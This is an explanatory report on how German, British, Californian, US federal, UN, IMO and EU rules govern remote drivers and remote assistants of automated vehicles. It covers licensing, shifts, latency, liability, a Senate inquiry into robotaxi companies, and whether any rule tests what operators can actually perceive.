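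An approval authority could calculate a minimum resolution from the stopping distance. With a link delay of 0.2 seconds, a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², a car at 80 km/h needs about 76 m to stop. At that distance, a person 0.5 m wide covers 12 pixels if the camera system records 32 pixels per degree. If a company spread 1,920 pixels across the whole 210 degrees, the person would cover 3 or 4 pixels, but the view would still be wide enough to comply with the rule on angles.

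Operators must be at least 21, have held a European licence for the type of vehicle for three years, and work for the vehicle's keeper. Both they and their station must be in Germany. They must take a breath test before work and may drive only one vehicle at a time (a fan-out of 1). Limits on driving hours and rules on rest breaks also apply to them. Their training must cover the causes and effects of latency, video faults, motion sickness, workload and situation awareness. The keeper must then check their driving regularly, on real trips or in a simulator.

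The law also limits the vehicle to 80 km/h and requires automatic emergency braking. The vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the link breaks, the operator leaves the seat, or the operator ignores a warning to pay attention.

The regulation partly protects operators from unfair blame. The vehicle's insurance must cover the operator's liability, and the keeper must store data from each remote drive and give it to anyone who needs it to pursue or defend a claim. An operator could then show, for instance, that the delay had risen sharply just before a crash. They could also show what the picture looked like if the keeper had stored enough of the video.

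### Technical supervision

Remote assistance falls under a different German law, the Road Traffic Act. Since 2021, the Act has allowed vehicles without a driver in approved areas if a person provides "technical supervision". It defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve driving manoeuvres for it, according to Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg (2026), a state inspectorate.

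When the vehicle cannot continue, it proposes a manoeuvre and supplies data for judging the situation, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. Motional and May Mobility work in a similar way, with the same risk of automation bias. The definition covers what the supervisor can do, but whether they can do it sensibly depends on the data. The phrase "data for judging the situation" could mean anything from twelve live cameras to a drawn scene.

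The difference between the two laws is partly justified, because a remote driver needs a wide view with almost no delay, while a supervisor can wait for the picture. But a supervisor who approves a manoeuvre past the delivery van still needs an image detailed enough to show the courier's shoes.

### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. When nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator, normally a company, has to detect and deal with problems. The government said in 2025 that it would bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026. The Act leaves most of the details that matter to people overseeing vehicles remotely, such as staffing and equipment, to regulations and licence conditions.

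The act does not set up a general system for remote driving. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, found in 2023 that no law expressly banned driving from beyond line of sight, although an older rule requires a driver to have "a full view of the road and traffic ahead". It is unclear whether a camera view meets this requirement, just as it is unclear whether one counts as "in sight" under the collision regulations for ships.

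The commission advised the government to ban this kind of remote driving unless a company had a safety driver in the vehicle or special permission, and to create a licensing system later. It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law there.

The commission's advice on blame fits the example of the wrong screen better than any enacted rule does. The commission thought that remote drivers should not face prosecution for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection or faulty equipment. The company should be responsible for those problems, and victims should receive compensation without having to prove who was at fault. This advice is easy to apply to a frozen picture but harder to apply to one that looks normal but is missing a pair of shoes, because the operator would first have to prove that the equipment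 had failed.

### California and the truck bill in Congress

California's Department of Motor Vehicles regulates remote operators through the permits it gives to companies. In the letters filed with Interiano's, Zoox wrote that it follows the department's training requirements, and Nuro wrote that the department reviews its California-based operators and adds them to the company's permits.

A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, so the company is answerable even though there is no driver to fine. The law also requires a telephone line for emergency crews and a way for them to talk to a remote operator through the car. During the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers found that calls to such a line could go unanswered.

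Another bill, California's SB 1246, would add requirements for remote assistants, remote drivers and local staff who attend incidents, with civil penalties for violations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses the bill for an April hearing.

The most advanced proposal in Congress concerns trucks and buses. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarises the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. Despite the paper's title, only the House transport committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard requiring manufacturers to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

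The bill would also require remote drivers to hold a commercial licence and would count time spent monitoring a truck as driving time. Federal rules let truckers drive for at most 11 hours in a shift, and Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, including breaks. Aurora might have to change its shifts, depending on what "monitoring" means. The term clearly covers an operator who watches ten trucks, but it may not cover one who waits for requests.

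The licence rule has a similar gap. Peters and colleagues explain that it covers "remote assistants performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task", while the bill takes its key terms from SAE's standard, under which a remote assistant performs no part of that task. A company could therefore argue that the rule does not apply to its assistants. The location rule is wider. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes the bill as requiring "all remote assistants" to be in the United States or its territories. The bill concerns commercial trucks and buses, so it would not affect the people in the Philippines who help Waymo's robotaxis.

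A committee of companies, unions, police and safety groups would advise on how many trucks one person may be responsible for without making the roads less safe. Leaving the number open is sensible, but the committee could not recommend a good limit unless companies disclosed how often their trucks sent requests for help.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, campaigners wanted the House to drop it, mainly because of its highway spending but also because of its rules on automated vehicles. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that Rick Larsen, the likely next chair of the committee, said there was no time to start from scratch. The provisions on remote staff therefore have a fair chance of returning in some form.

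### What the Senate investigation found

Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026. In one, he asked how often operators help a vehicle and how often their input changes the vehicle's plan. No company answered with a figure.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request remote help. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes quickly as the software improves and that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the software usually finds the answer before an operator does. Nuro cited security, privacy and business concerns. Aurora offered to brief the senator's staff in private.

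A cautious car that often requests help may be safer than one that never does, so ranking companies by requests alone could reward the wrong behaviour. But if companies count requests differently, a regulator can define what they should count. Waymo already records requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. The second half of Markey's question, about how often human input changes the plan, also avoids Waymo's objection, because it excludes requests that the software resolves itself. A regulator could collect these figures confidentially, as regulators do with other trade secrets.

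The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey was also concerned about operators' qualifications. About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, not US ones. Motional is the only other company with operators who lack a US licence, and a few of its operators cannot get one because of a disability.

| Company | Licence | Training | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | Coursework, shadowing, supervised practice | 12-hour day or night shifts |
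| May Mobility | US | Simulations, then supervised work with live vehicles | 8¼ hours, including 80 minutes of breaks |
| Motional | US, with a few exceptions | About 60 days | Not given |
| Nuro | US | "Structured qualification programs" | Not given |
| Tesla | US, for at least 3 years | Classroom, time at the wheel, simulated cases | About 7½ hours of active work, plus breaks |
| Waymo | US or Philippine | A certificate for each type of request, renewed every 6 months | Shifts of about 9 hours |
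| Zoox | US | Follows California's requirements | Not given |

Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one because traffic rules differ. This is a fair point about rules such as when to stop for a school bus. Waymo replies that it teaches its Philippine staff the local rules, and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. But the operator who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was also in the United States, in Michigan.

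A driving test also partly measures the wrong skill. It shows that somebody can control a car while looking through its windscreen, but not that they can tell from a compressed picture whether a bus's lights are flashing. Waymo screens for colour blindness and spatial ability and certifies people separately for each type of request, which is closer to the job. The company has not published how many candidates fail or how often certified operators are wrong.

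Companies differ more on operators' breaks than on licences. May Mobility gives operators 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes of work, which is consistent with evidence on how quickly attention fades. A 12-hour night shift at Aurora is harder to reconcile with that evidence, although its operators also get breaks and can report fatigue without penalty. Fatigue also depends on how many requests operators receive, one of the figures the companies withheld.

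According to Markey's office, no federal standards govern remote assistance. Zoox's robotaxis, however, operate under an NHTSA exemption, which Zoox wrote allows remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. NHTSA could attach similar conditions to other exemptions, but companies whose cars meet the ordinary vehicle standards do not need an exemption.

### The industry's best practice and Waymo's audit

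With no federal standard, companies point to the best practice that the industry consortium AVSC published in 2023. According to Interiano, Aurora led the effort to write its definitions. The document separates assistance from driving much as SAE's standard does, and it also covers training and how staff should respond when a vehicle requests help.

In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme. The auditors spent several days at one of its centres, reviewed training and daily work, and checked whether staff were assisting and not driving. Waymo wrote to Markey that the audit had confirmed it followed best practice, and that it knew of no other company that had undergone such an audit.

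The outside audit was a more reliable way to settle whether staff are secretly driving than the company's own assurance. But it could only be as demanding as its standard, which companies in the industry wrote. As Waymo describes it, the audit checked whether the company followed its procedures. An operator can follow every procedure and still misread a picture, and Waymo does not mention a test in which auditors showed operators difficult scenes and counted the mistakes.

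### The bill that Markey promised

When Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026, he asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote operators. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he would soon introduce a bill with standards for where operators work, what qualifications they need, how much latency is acceptable and what companies must report. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

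This is separate from the AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced two months earlier. That bill would make companies report injuries, unplanned stops and the miles their vehicles drive. Reports of unplanned stops would have shown the scale of the stoppages during the San Francisco power cut without a special request from the state. They would not show how often an operator helped a car that then drove on normally.

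A latency standard for remote assistance would be the hardest part of the promised bill to write well, because no research has established how much delay is dangerous. Setting advice to expire a fixed time after the camera captured the picture would do more good than limiting only the delay on the link.

### International rules for vehicles and ships

A United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, which was due to consider it in June. The draft relies mainly on evidence from manufacturers, who would have to run a safety management system, present a safety case and monitor their vehicles on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

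Under this approach, whether an assessor examines what remote operators see depends on the manufacturer's argument. If the argument relies on an operator recognising a school bus, the assessor should ask for evidence that operators recognise one through the actual cameras and link. If the manufacturer argues that the ADS is safe without any help, as Aurora and Zoox do, the assessor may never look at the operator's screen. The Austin incident is a reason to look anyway, because the car had stopped correctly and drove on only after a person's answer.

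The IMO plans to make a version of its voluntary code for autonomous ships mandatory from 2032. During drafting, member states agreed that every such ship must have a human master, who need not be on board. This makes the master answerable for the ship but does not by itself establish what the master must be able to see, hear or feel. A master ashore who is responsible for a ship in heavy weather without any sense of its movement could easily become a moral crumple zone.

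### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the fullest general description of human oversight in law. Article 14 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge have to be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
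- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The duty to make people aware of automation bias is welcome but probably too weak, since wrong advice misled even doctors with AI training in Qazi and colleagues' experiment. There is better evidence for having people answer before they see the software's suggestion.

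The power to stop a system also depends on somebody watching it. Waymo's operators do not monitor any particular car, so a stop button would have been no use to them until a car sent a request for help. Stopping is not always safe either, since stopped cars have blocked fire crews in San Francisco. The phrase "safe state" allows for this, but somebody still has to work out what a safe state is for a car at a dark junction.

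Article 14, like the AI Act's other high-risk requirements, does not apply directly to most vehicles. Cars, trucks, ships, trains and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and the European Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The act also excludes systems used only for military or defence purposes, so it would not have covered the drone operations in Uruzgan or Kabul.

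The EU AI Act may still apply to remote operation through its rules on workplace AI. Its high-risk category includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers. Software that scores remote operators on attention or accuracy could therefore need human oversight under Article 14 before the software that drives the car does.

Under the act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as monitoring workers, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

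### Whether the rules test perception

Most of these rules are about the operator: where they sit, which licence they hold, how long they work and what they have the power to do. An inspector can easily check such rules by looking at a licence or a rota. Some also help indirectly, because a rested operator notices more than a tired one. But an operator who meets all these requirements can still be looking at a picture in which the courier's shoes are missing.

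Germany's remote driving regulation comes closest to testing what the operator can perceive, with rules on the view, the sound and the delay. It sets numerical requirements for angles and delay, but not for the most important requirement, that the operator can tell what an object is. For remote assistance, none of the rules sets a minimum standard for the picture, although the operator's answer may decide whether a car passes a school bus.

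A direct test would be fairly simple. An inspector could play recorded scenes with known hazards on a company's own workstation, at the worst picture quality and longest delay the company allows, and ask operators what they see. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a similar test using a ball and a brake pedal. For remote assistance, the test should include real questions that the software sends to operators, including some where the software is wrong, and operators should be able to answer "cannot tell".

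Companies could train their staff for the test, so the inspector would need new scenes each time. Recorded scenes also cannot react to what an operator does, which makes them less suitable for remote driving. German law provides another source of evidence by requiring each keeper of a remotely driven vehicle to commission independent research on its effects on traffic and the operator, and on whether the regulation's requirements are appropriate. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so the first reports should arrive around the end of 2028, two years before the regulation expires.
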